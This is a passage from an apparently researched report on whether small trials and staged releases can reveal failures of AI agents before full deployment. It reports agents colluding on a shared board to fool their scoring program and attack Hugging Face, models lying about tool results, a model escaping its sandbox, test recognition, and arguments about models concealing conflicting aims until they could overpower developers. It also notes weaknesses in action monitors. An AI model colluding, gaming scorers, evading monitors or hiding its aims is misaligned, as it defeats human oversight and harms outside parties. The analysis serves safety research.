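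*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with groups on six sets of tasks. The groups differed in how they were organised:

- Independent agents worked separately.
- Centralised groups had one agent in charge.
- Decentralised groups let agents deal directly with one another.
- Hybrid groups mixed central direction with direct contact.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Performance depended on whether the form of coordination suited the task, and a poor match made it worse. This makes sense because ten agents can easily divide up ten contracts to check, but would get in each other's way when planning a journey in which every booking depends on the last. Testing a group on one kind of work therefore doesn't show that it will do equally well on another.

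*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varies the number of agents more directly, using groups of agents that build web applications. The number of tokens (short pieces of text) processed per agent fell as the group grew to about eight agents, then rose. The pattern resembles Gunther's law for computers, in which coordination eventually uses more capacity than an extra machine adds. But token counts don't measure mistakes, so a group of 20 could be less efficient than a group of eight without making more of them.

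These experiments give evidence that the kind of failure changes as the number of agents grows, since an agent working alone can't favour the first of several offers or waste effort coordinating with others. The evidence is weaker on whether failures per agent rise or fall, and the experiments don't establish either.

### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about larger numbers of agents comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three investigators for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

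OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help on an internal service that other agents also used. Another agent wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning when it discovered the messages.

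Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They used the board to look for a general way to fool the program that scored their answers, which would have helped all of them.

The agents also divided up the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of these on. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. An agent working alone can't use the results of an experiment that ends its run, but other agents in a group can.

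On 11 July, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. About 700 agents took part in all. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents joined in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

The 700 attackers were more than half of the board's users but a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. The investigation covered agents that used the board, so it can't show how many others would have joined if they had found it.

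The incident is closest to collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms, since the agents cooperated when OpenAI wanted them to work separately. The fault was also partly in the individual agents, many of which were already trying to cheat before they made contact. Contact turned their separate attempts into a joint project that could affect far more people and machines.

The agents also coordinated badly at times. They developed a system for objecting to each other's plans, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal. Nobody answered in time, and the agent went ahead. On 13 July, a different agent accidentally impersonated another user of the board and triggered an action nobody wanted.

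The agents may have done much of their work because of a shared mistake. They had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would check how each agent had obtained its answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round an obstacle that didn't exist. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and newcomers were exposed to the false belief on the board, so two of the mechanisms described earlier probably reinforced each other.

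Some details are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The AI analysts made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. The investigators also couldn't tell how much cooperation helped the attackers, which never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

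### Whether ten agents would have revealed it

We can only infer from the full-scale run whether a smaller one would have shown the same failures. A run with ten agents would very likely have shown the attempts to cheat, because if 35% of the tasks were impossible, ten randomly chosen tasks would include at least one of them 99% of the time.

Contact between agents would have been much less likely in a run of ten. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents, but if there were 20,000, the board's 1,200 users would be 6% of them. If each of ten agents had a 6% chance of looking in the right place, at least two would do so in about 12% of runs. Even that is probably too high, because most of the 1,200 found a board that was already busy, while in a run of ten, one of the agents would have had to start it.

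Ten agents also couldn't have supported the division of labour that followed. Wijk and colleagues attribute the ambitious joint projects to the simultaneous launch of tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. In a group that large, one agent nearly always has time left to coordinate, and another is close enough to finishing that it can take a risk. A ten-agent run would probably have produced a report of a few agents cheating on impossible tasks, which is worrying but gives little indication of an attack by 700 agents.

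A small test might have done better if the testers had given ten agents access to a message board where simulated agents were already planning to attack a fictitious company. Over 90% of the agents active on the real board joined the attack. If each of the ten had even a 50% chance of joining, all ten would refuse in only about one of every 1,000 runs. The testers would be creating the dangerous condition instead of waiting for it, as they do when they switch off a cache during a pilot. But they must first think of the condition, and ten agents might respond differently to simulated messages than to messages from hundreds of real agents.

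OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating through the same internal service in May. In early July, agents sent so much traffic through the service that it stopped working, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the service with a fresh copy and approved new runs on 7 July. The first message appeared on the new copy the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack.

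The outage is an exception to the rule that small trials are safer places to look for trouble. Engineers noticed the misuse because thousands of agents overloaded the service, whereas ten would have added hardly any traffic and might have gone unnoticed. As at TSB, however, the people in charge saw part of the problem and continued before they understood the rest.

### How 30,000 agents compare

The agents on Anthropic's platform far outnumber those in the published experiments.

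| Setting | Number of agents | How many times larger Anthropic's platform is |
|---|---|---|
| Most efficient group in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* | about 8 | 3,750 |
| Smaller market built by Bansal and colleagues | 132 | 227 |
| Larger market built by Bansal and colleagues | 400 | 75 |
| Message board studied by Wijk and colleagues | about 1,200 | 25 |
| Anthropic's platform, August 2026 | about 30,000 | 1 |

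The comparison could mislead in either direction, because the number of agents that can affect one another matters more than the total. If all 30,000 agents could contact one another, there would be about 450 million possible pairs, compared with about 80,000 in the larger market. If they worked in 3,000 separate groups of ten, experiments with ten agents would be a fair guide to most of what could go wrong. But OpenAI also intended its agents to be separate, so a company can't rely on its description of the system to decide which case applies.

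Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that an automatic monitor at Anthropic checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

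Those figures measure how much the monitors examine, but not how much they miss. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors overlook harmful actions. Checking actions one at a time is a particularly weak defence against a group of agents, because a request for help looks harmless until hundreds of them have answered it. Human review could also become a bottleneck, like Waymo's remote staff, if the number of agents grows faster than the number of reviewers.

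Rare faults will cause more incidents as the number of agents grows, even if the agents never interact. A developer could separate this effect from that of group size by keeping the total number of agents fixed and varying the size of the groups, much as the French job-placement experiment varied the share of people treated in each area. It could run 10,000 agents in 1,000 isolated groups of ten and another 10,000 in ten isolated groups of 1,000, with the same mix of tasks. Faults in single agents should be equally common in both halves, so a clear difference in incidents per agent would suggest that interaction affects the failure rate. The large groups would provide only ten trials of a failure that involves a whole group, so ten trials without one would be weak evidence against such a failure, as with the booking site's ten busy evenings.

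## Predicting a full release from a sample of use

A developer may be able to run only ten large groups of agents, but it can test millions of single conversations. Even a million conversations are too few to reliably reveal the rarest failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of every ten million conversations on average, and the conversations are independent, a test of one million has only about a 10% chance of producing a single case.

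| Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost certain |

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million would probably miss it, but a service that handled a billion would have about 100 failures. If a test of a million conversations finds no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

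Someone also has to recognise the failure. If it occurs on average once in ten million conversations, and an automatic checker wrongly flags one good conversation in 10,000, the checker will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure.

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to forecast rare failures by measuring how close a model comes to failing in a small test. OpenAI runs a new model on past conversations and counts how often it misbehaves.

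### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous question 999 times and answer it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a question's elicitation probability as the chance that it gets a bad answer. They can use the probability that the model gives to each word to calculate its chance of replying with a specific sentence, so they get a measurement even from questions that the model would nearly always refuse.

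Their forecast uses only the questions that come closest to succeeding:

1. Take a random sample of questions, say 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. One question in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and ten in 1,000, or one in 100, reach the tenth highest. If one question in n reaches a score of ψ, fit the straight line ln(1/n) = aψ + b to these ten points.
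4. Choose a larger n, such as 100,000, and solve the equation for ψ. Converting back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) gives the forecast for the worst of 100,000 questions.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern and offer an intuitive argument for it, but no proof.

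Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 questions, the highest probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth-highest is 10⁻⁸. On a line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of questions halves the exponent. The forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 questions and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. The developer would then expect at least one of the 100,000 questions to get a harmful answer about one in every ten times it is asked, even though asking the original 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

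The forecast in this example is sensitive to the highest probability in the sample. If that probability had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 questions would be about 1% instead of 10%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on which questions are in the sample.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of n questions gets a bad answer when each is asked once:

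1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 questions each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Experiments also showed that the overall risk could be high even when no single question was likely to produce a failure.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. For each topic, an AI model wrote 100,000 questions. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 questions, and the total risk for up to 500,000. They say their longest forecasts cover three orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1,000.

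For the worst question, the extreme-value method was off by an average factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to go ahead with a release.

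Most of these probabilities were tiny, so an error by a factor of 50 was usually small in absolute terms, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. An error that large would still matter to a service with a billion users. The errors also varied a lot. When the researchers forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the results were within a factor of ten.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one sentence, but a model can phrase the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error there was a factor of only about 1.5.

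They also tried 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants, to see which would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points. But the average error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the sample had produced the bad choice, which are the ones a developer most needs to forecast. The simpler method's error on those questions was 18 points.

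Jones and colleagues say that forecasting for billions of questions "only requires slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 questions to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as they tested. In one experiment, their forecasts were slightly too high, and the bias grew as they extrapolated further.

The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question after release as in the test, but attackers who learn from one another will change their questions. It can't predict overload either, because an elicitation probability depends on the question and not on how many other people are using the service.

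Newer methods measure how often rare failures occur instead of extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which here means altering a model's internal activity so that it fails more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the original gives it once in a million, each harmful answer from the altered model counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. A few thousand samples can then estimate a rate that would otherwise take millions of samples to estimate.

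*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of a rare failure in steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those answers is very long, and one in ten of the very long answers is extreme, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extreme answer. The method estimated such rates for 12 models, with as few as 200 tests. However, it generates its prompts by turning random numbers into words, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results don't show how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

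### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI starts from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises a method called Deployment Simulation, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. It has five steps:

1. Choose random conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users. Keep each one up to a particular user message and delete everything after it.
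2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use another AI model to count each known kind. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, count the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 Thinking. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts covered 20 behaviours, of which 11 were forbidden content, such as harassment, and nine were misconduct by the model, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

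For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which the researchers couldn't have adjusted to fit the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

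### How the forecasts compared with real rates

The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurred ten times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Rate with the previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
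| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where lying about tools became three times as common and the replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. In the last row, the replay predicted that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became more common, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

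Williams and colleagues compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Both methods covered nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, the rate of a given kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. This is a clear advantage, though the number of cases is small.

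The replay had more difficulty beating a forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it did better than this forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it did not do better overall on the statistical measure the researchers had registered. The replay had come out ahead in an earlier version of the analysis, until the researchers corrected a copying error in one of the old rates.

For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change. OpenAI reasonably considers changes this large the most important to forecast. But a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed.

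To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, but this one missed some by a wide margin. Without these differences between the replay and the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate responses differed from the live version. They fixed this after making the forecasts in the table.

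Some error would remain even then, because the rates change over time. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with one model than it changed from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions after release. Using the most recent conversations might reduce this error.

### The one new misbehaviour

Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the work as a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misconduct that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When they later simulated that release, their automatic search found calculator hacking. They conclude that the method would have revealed the problem in advance, but the test involved one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

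For GPT-5.4, a search of the 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misconduct. If the search detects anything that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out new kinds with a rate above about 3 in 100,000. A behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses.

OpenAI says the replay can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The failure in the first table of this section, at one in ten million, is 50 times rarer. OpenAI therefore recommends continuing tests that deliberately provoke severe failures. Williams and colleagues suggest that riskier conversations could be sampled more often in future versions, with a correction for this, as in importance sampling.

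### Whether the replay looks like a test

A forecast is less useful if the model behaves better because it recognises a test. To check whether replayed conversations looked like tests, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Many conventional tests have obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions.

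The similar percentages show that replay removes the most obvious clues that a conversation is a test, probably because real users wrote the messages. The model might still be able to tell replayed conversations from real ones, since it never had to compare them directly. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply suggests that the figure for replay is slightly lower because tool errors make models suspect a test.

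### Replaying work that uses tools

Replay is harder when a model edits files, runs programs or sends messages. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the tools. To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, it tried this on about 120,000 records of its employees' programming work with GPT-5.4. The imitating model had access to the original record, the code as it was at the time and a database of earlier tool responses, as well as read-only access to some network services.

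The researchers then showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated version of the same piece of work. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4, the rates of misconduct were also close to the real ones. These results show that the simulated tools were realistic for a model whose behaviour was already on record, but they are weaker evidence about a new model that behaves differently.

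Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original record helps less when the new model acts differently from the earlier one. This could matter in cases like OpenAI's long-running model, which found a way out of its sandbox where earlier models had given up. A record of an earlier model giving up doesn't show what happens after a model gets past the obstacle, so the imitator would have to invent it.

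### Outside checks

OpenAI developed this method, tested it on its own models and used its own models as judges. No independent replication seems to have appeared. Outsiders lack the private conversations the method needs, so OpenAI tried the method on WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share.

With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. However, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which give those behaviours few chances to occur.

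Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model found fault with their answers. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is the closest thing to an outside check so far, but it tests which model is better, not how often a failure will occur. Sheahan and Carroll warn that their judge may favour OpenAI's models, although another OpenAI judge gave almost the same order. They add that both rankings may mostly reflect common, minor faults.

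Eshra and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University agree with OpenAI that the replay is less precise for rarer failures. They commented on the published method but did not rerun it.

Another weakness of the judges is that they often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. OpenAI says this reasoning is less useful for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor. Tomek Korbak, one of the main researchers behind Deployment Simulation, is "deeply worried" about this, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. If the reasoning no longer reveals a deception, the judge could miss it both in the replay and after release, and the forecast would look accurate because both counts were too low.

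### What a staged release adds to replay

A replay treats each conversation separately, so it doesn't test for overload. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar limit in the simulations that the bank Nubank uses to test its customer-service agents. Nubank can run 100 test conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls this way. But the simulations use imitations of any tools that store or change data, so they don't test delays or the behaviour of the bank's own systems. Nubank therefore also evaluates its agents with real customers.

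A staged release sends real requests through the live service, so it can reveal faults that a replay misses, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests. It also adds load, but an early stage, like a canary, adds little to the shared parts of the service.

Replay also leaves out contact between agents, such as the contact that preceded the July attack on Hugging Face. A staged release allows such contact if the agents share a service, but an early stage may include too few agents.

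Compared with replaying old conversations, a staged release is probably most useful for showing how users react to the new model. In a replay, the user's messages were written to the old model, and the conversation ends after the new model responds. In a staged release, users can object, keep talking or try something new. Replaying the searches that people typed into Bing before it had a chatbot would not have produced the long conversations that caused trouble in 2023.

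In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several exchanges didn't noticeably improve its forecasts. This suggests that users' immediate reactions matter little for these 20 behaviours when the new model resembles the old one. It is weaker evidence about what happens over weeks, as people discover what a more capable model can do. Even an early stage of deployment shows these longer-term effects only for the people who have access.

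A small stage can also correct a bad forecast quickly if the behaviour is fairly common. GPT-5.4 would have produced about 35 cases of calculator hacking in its first 100,000 responses, whereas the replay had predicted about two. But to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, the developer would still need about 30 million live conversations.

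## Whether a limited trial can test a system that recognises it

Thirty million conversations without a failure are good evidence against a fault that strikes at random, but much weaker evidence against one that a model conceals because it recognises the trial. A database can't deliberately conceal a weakness until every user has arrived. Some researchers argue that a capable AI model could, by behaving well while it had few users and little power, then acting differently once it had more.

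Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has aims that conflict with the developer's own. The developer also assumes that a model without such aims would pass any trial. If a model with conflicting aims would reveal them in one conversation in 10,000, then 30,000 clean conversations reduce the chance from 10% to about half a percent. If it would never reveal them during a trial, the result will be clean either way, and the chance stays at 10% however long the trial lasts.

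"Aims" here means whatever consistently steers a model's choices towards some outcome. The argument doesn't depend on whether the model has feelings or experiences.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It concerns the alignment of AI far more capable than people, which means getting the AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems because people survive them. But Yudkowsky expects that a system will eventually be able to kill everyone if its alignment has failed. He concludes that alignment must work on the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to make a second.

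He gives several reasons why testing weaker systems is poor preparation for deploying stronger ones. Some problems may appear only in more capable systems, such as a model deliberately appearing better aligned than it is. If that problem appears about as early as the average problem, around half of the others will appear only after it, when developers can no longer assume that a model that behaves well is aligned. A model also can't decide whether to take a real opportunity to overpower its developers until it has one.

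Developers could try to provoke these problems early, much as engineers switch off a cache during a pilot. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only if the developers predict which problems will appear, reproduce them realistically and find solutions that still work in the more capable system.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage that Adler, a former OpenAI employee, quotes in his review, they describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to resist correction, and "after", when it would win any conflict. They write that ideas "can only be tested before the gap" but have to work after it.

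Yudkowsky (2026) argues by analogy in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, even if they don't become any cleverer in between, because they can judge for themselves when stealing is worthwhile. This version of the argument matters most for staged deployment, which often gives the same model more access.

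### Three premises

The argument combines three premises:

- The model has aims that conflict with its developers' and extend beyond the task it is doing.
- It can distinguish a stage at which acting on those aims would fail from one at which it would succeed.
- Nobody can reverse the failure.

If the first premise is false, the model may still fail, but in the ways ordinary software does. If the second is false, the model will sometimes act too early and reveal itself. If the third is false, the developer can withdraw the model and learn from what happened, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

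Yudkowsky supports the first premise partly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have as many surviving descendants as possible, but they invented contraception once they were clever enough. Similarly, training might produce a model that behaves as intended during training but pursues something else in new conditions. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably have stayed friendly across the range of behaviour seen today.

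Neither analogy settles whether a limited trial can test a system that recognises it. In the incidents at limited stages, models took actions nobody had authorised, but mostly to finish a task or improve a score. This is evidence that models can ignore limits, but much weaker evidence that they have aims that persist across tasks.

The third premise is easier to accept for some systems than for others. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall published weights. Adler adds that a sufficiently capable model might copy itself off its developer's computers and spread, and then nobody could switch it off.

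Even so, a failure that nobody can reverse may be very unlikely. Joe Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison. People drink it anyway because they have good reason to think it doesn't. He also notes that the moon landing succeeded on the first try because engineers had learned enough from safer tests that closely resembled it. The dispute is therefore mainly about the second premise and how closely a safe trial can resemble the dangerous situation.

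Carlsmith also distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could become able to disempower humanity. One system could do it alone, or several could do it by coordinating. Several could also do it without coordinating, if they all sought power, either within a short period or over a longer one. The longer period gives people more time to notice and correct each attempt. The last three ways depend on how many systems are running and what they control. A release could therefore pass the point of no return by adding copies of a model that had behaved well for months, and Carlsmith warns that people may not know when they have reached that point.

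### The case for learning by degrees

The best reply is that deployment can move from a limited trial to full scale in small steps. If each stage is close to the last, most of what worked before should work again, and small failures should give warning of larger ones, as the early incidents with OpenAI's long-running model did. OpenAI relied on similar reasoning in 2019, when it released GPT-2 one size at a time.

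Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares such safeguards to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay argues that even if developers can't reliably align a model on the first attempt, they can catch and correct misalignment after building or deploying the model.

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but denies that developers can learn nothing useful before it. His main points are:

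- Developers can keep training a model as its intelligence gradually increases, so its alignment never has to survive one drastic jump.
- Before any AI system could overpower humanity, others would have done things that were only slightly less impressive. Training rewards impressive work, so it should weed out models that hide their abilities.
- Those earlier systems could speed up research on alignment.
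- Researchers can study deliberate deception in advance. If they solve it, they can then study the problems that it would have hidden.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because training may weed out models that hide what they can do but could still miss a model that does excellent work while hiding what it would do with more power. Christiano himself expects that, at some level of capability, models with many different motives would behave well in training to preserve their influence.

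He also concedes that there is a good chance an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. A developer could then succeed at every commercial stage without having solved alignment, the problem that matters at the last stage.

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky objects that experiments won't teach enough, though he denies ever having claimed that they teach nothing. He also argues that gradual change doesn't guarantee time to respond. German troops crossed into France in 1940 one battalion after another, but France couldn't rebuild its defences after the first battalion crossed and before the second arrived.

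Several readers reply in the comments below the essay that this does not address the main disagreement. One of them suggests assigning a probability of irreversible catastrophe to each level of capability. How much preparation lowers that probability depends on how much time developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time and how similar those systems are to the next ones. Neither the essay nor its critics estimate how much of the preparation carries over to the next systems. Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman system among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

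### Small steps and patient models

How much small steps help depends on how long a model would wait before acting against its developers. Suppose the model can accurately judge its chance of success at each stage, and the developers would notice and survive any failed attempt. An impatient model acts as soon as its chance exceeds 10%, while a patient one waits until it exceeds 90%.

| Chance of success at successive stages | Impatient model | Patient model |
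|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 50%, 95% | Acts at 20%, so developers get a warning 80% of the time | Acts at 95%, so developers get a warning 5% of the time |
| 5%, 95% | Acts at 95%, so developers get a warning 5% of the time | Acts at 95%, so developers get a warning 5% of the time |

Smaller steps turn a probable disaster into a probable warning with the impatient model, but make no difference with the patient one. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires only one large step or one patient model. People who rely on gradual release must assume both that the steps are small and that at least some models will act too soon, through impatience or because they misjudge their chances.

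Today's models do act too soon. OpenAI's long-running model and the agents that attacked Hugging Face both misbehaved where people could find out, which supports the hope that lesser failures will give warning of worse ones. But a model that was waiting for a better chance would have caused no incident, so the record of incidents can't show how many such models there are. Correcting the models that get caught could also teach them only to avoid whatever gave them away. Yudkowsky warns that a problem may return after a first repair.

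The steps are not always small, either. The number of organisations using Mythos Preview grew fourfold in one step, and OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra to paying customers within days. Capability can also jump, as it did with the long-running model.

Adler considers getting round the problem by detecting failed alignment early and switching the system off before it can escape. He objects that this scheme would itself have to work the first time it mattered, but he is torn, because extra protection ought to help somewhat. Developers can at least practise part of the scheme. OpenAI has paused access to models several times, which shows that it can do so when a model doesn't resist.

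### What researchers have measured about tests

The second premise has the most direct measurements. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Researchers usually measure this by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test.

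A tenfold rise in test awareness within one training run means that early test results may not be comparable with later ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognised 2% of tests, it would misbehave in 4.9% of all tests. If it recognised 20.6%, it would misbehave in about 4%, so it would seem to have improved by almost a fifth even though its behaviour in situations it thinks are real hadn't changed. If it recognised 99%, it would misbehave in 0.05%.

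That example assumes that recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, which a count of its remarks about being tested can't establish. A model might note that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. It would help to compare its behaviour in tests where it made such a remark with its behaviour in tests where it didn't, but the most obvious tests may also be the most extreme, so the behaviour could differ for other reasons.

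The count can also miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. If GPT-6 Astra's less revealing written reasoning also omits remarks about being tested, the model could recognise more tests than its predecessor while mentioning fewer.

Whether a system recognises a test also depends on how realistic the test is. OpenAI's replay experiments showed that more realistic tests can remove many of the clues, at least in ordinary chats.

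### Recognising a limited release

All these figures concern the difference between a test and real use. A limited release is real use, with real customers, real files and mistakes that have consequences. A model that could spot every artificial test might still be unable to tell whether it was serving 1,000 people or 100 million, because one conversation contains almost no information about how many others are taking place.

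Some stages would be easier for a model to recognise than others. During internal deployment, a model may work on its developer's code and post to the company Slack. Vetted customers of a cybersecurity model send an unusual mix of requests, and their version may have fewer automatic blocks. An agent with a web browser could read news reports about its release. Agents that run for days have more time to come across such clues, as those in OpenAI's July test came across one another.

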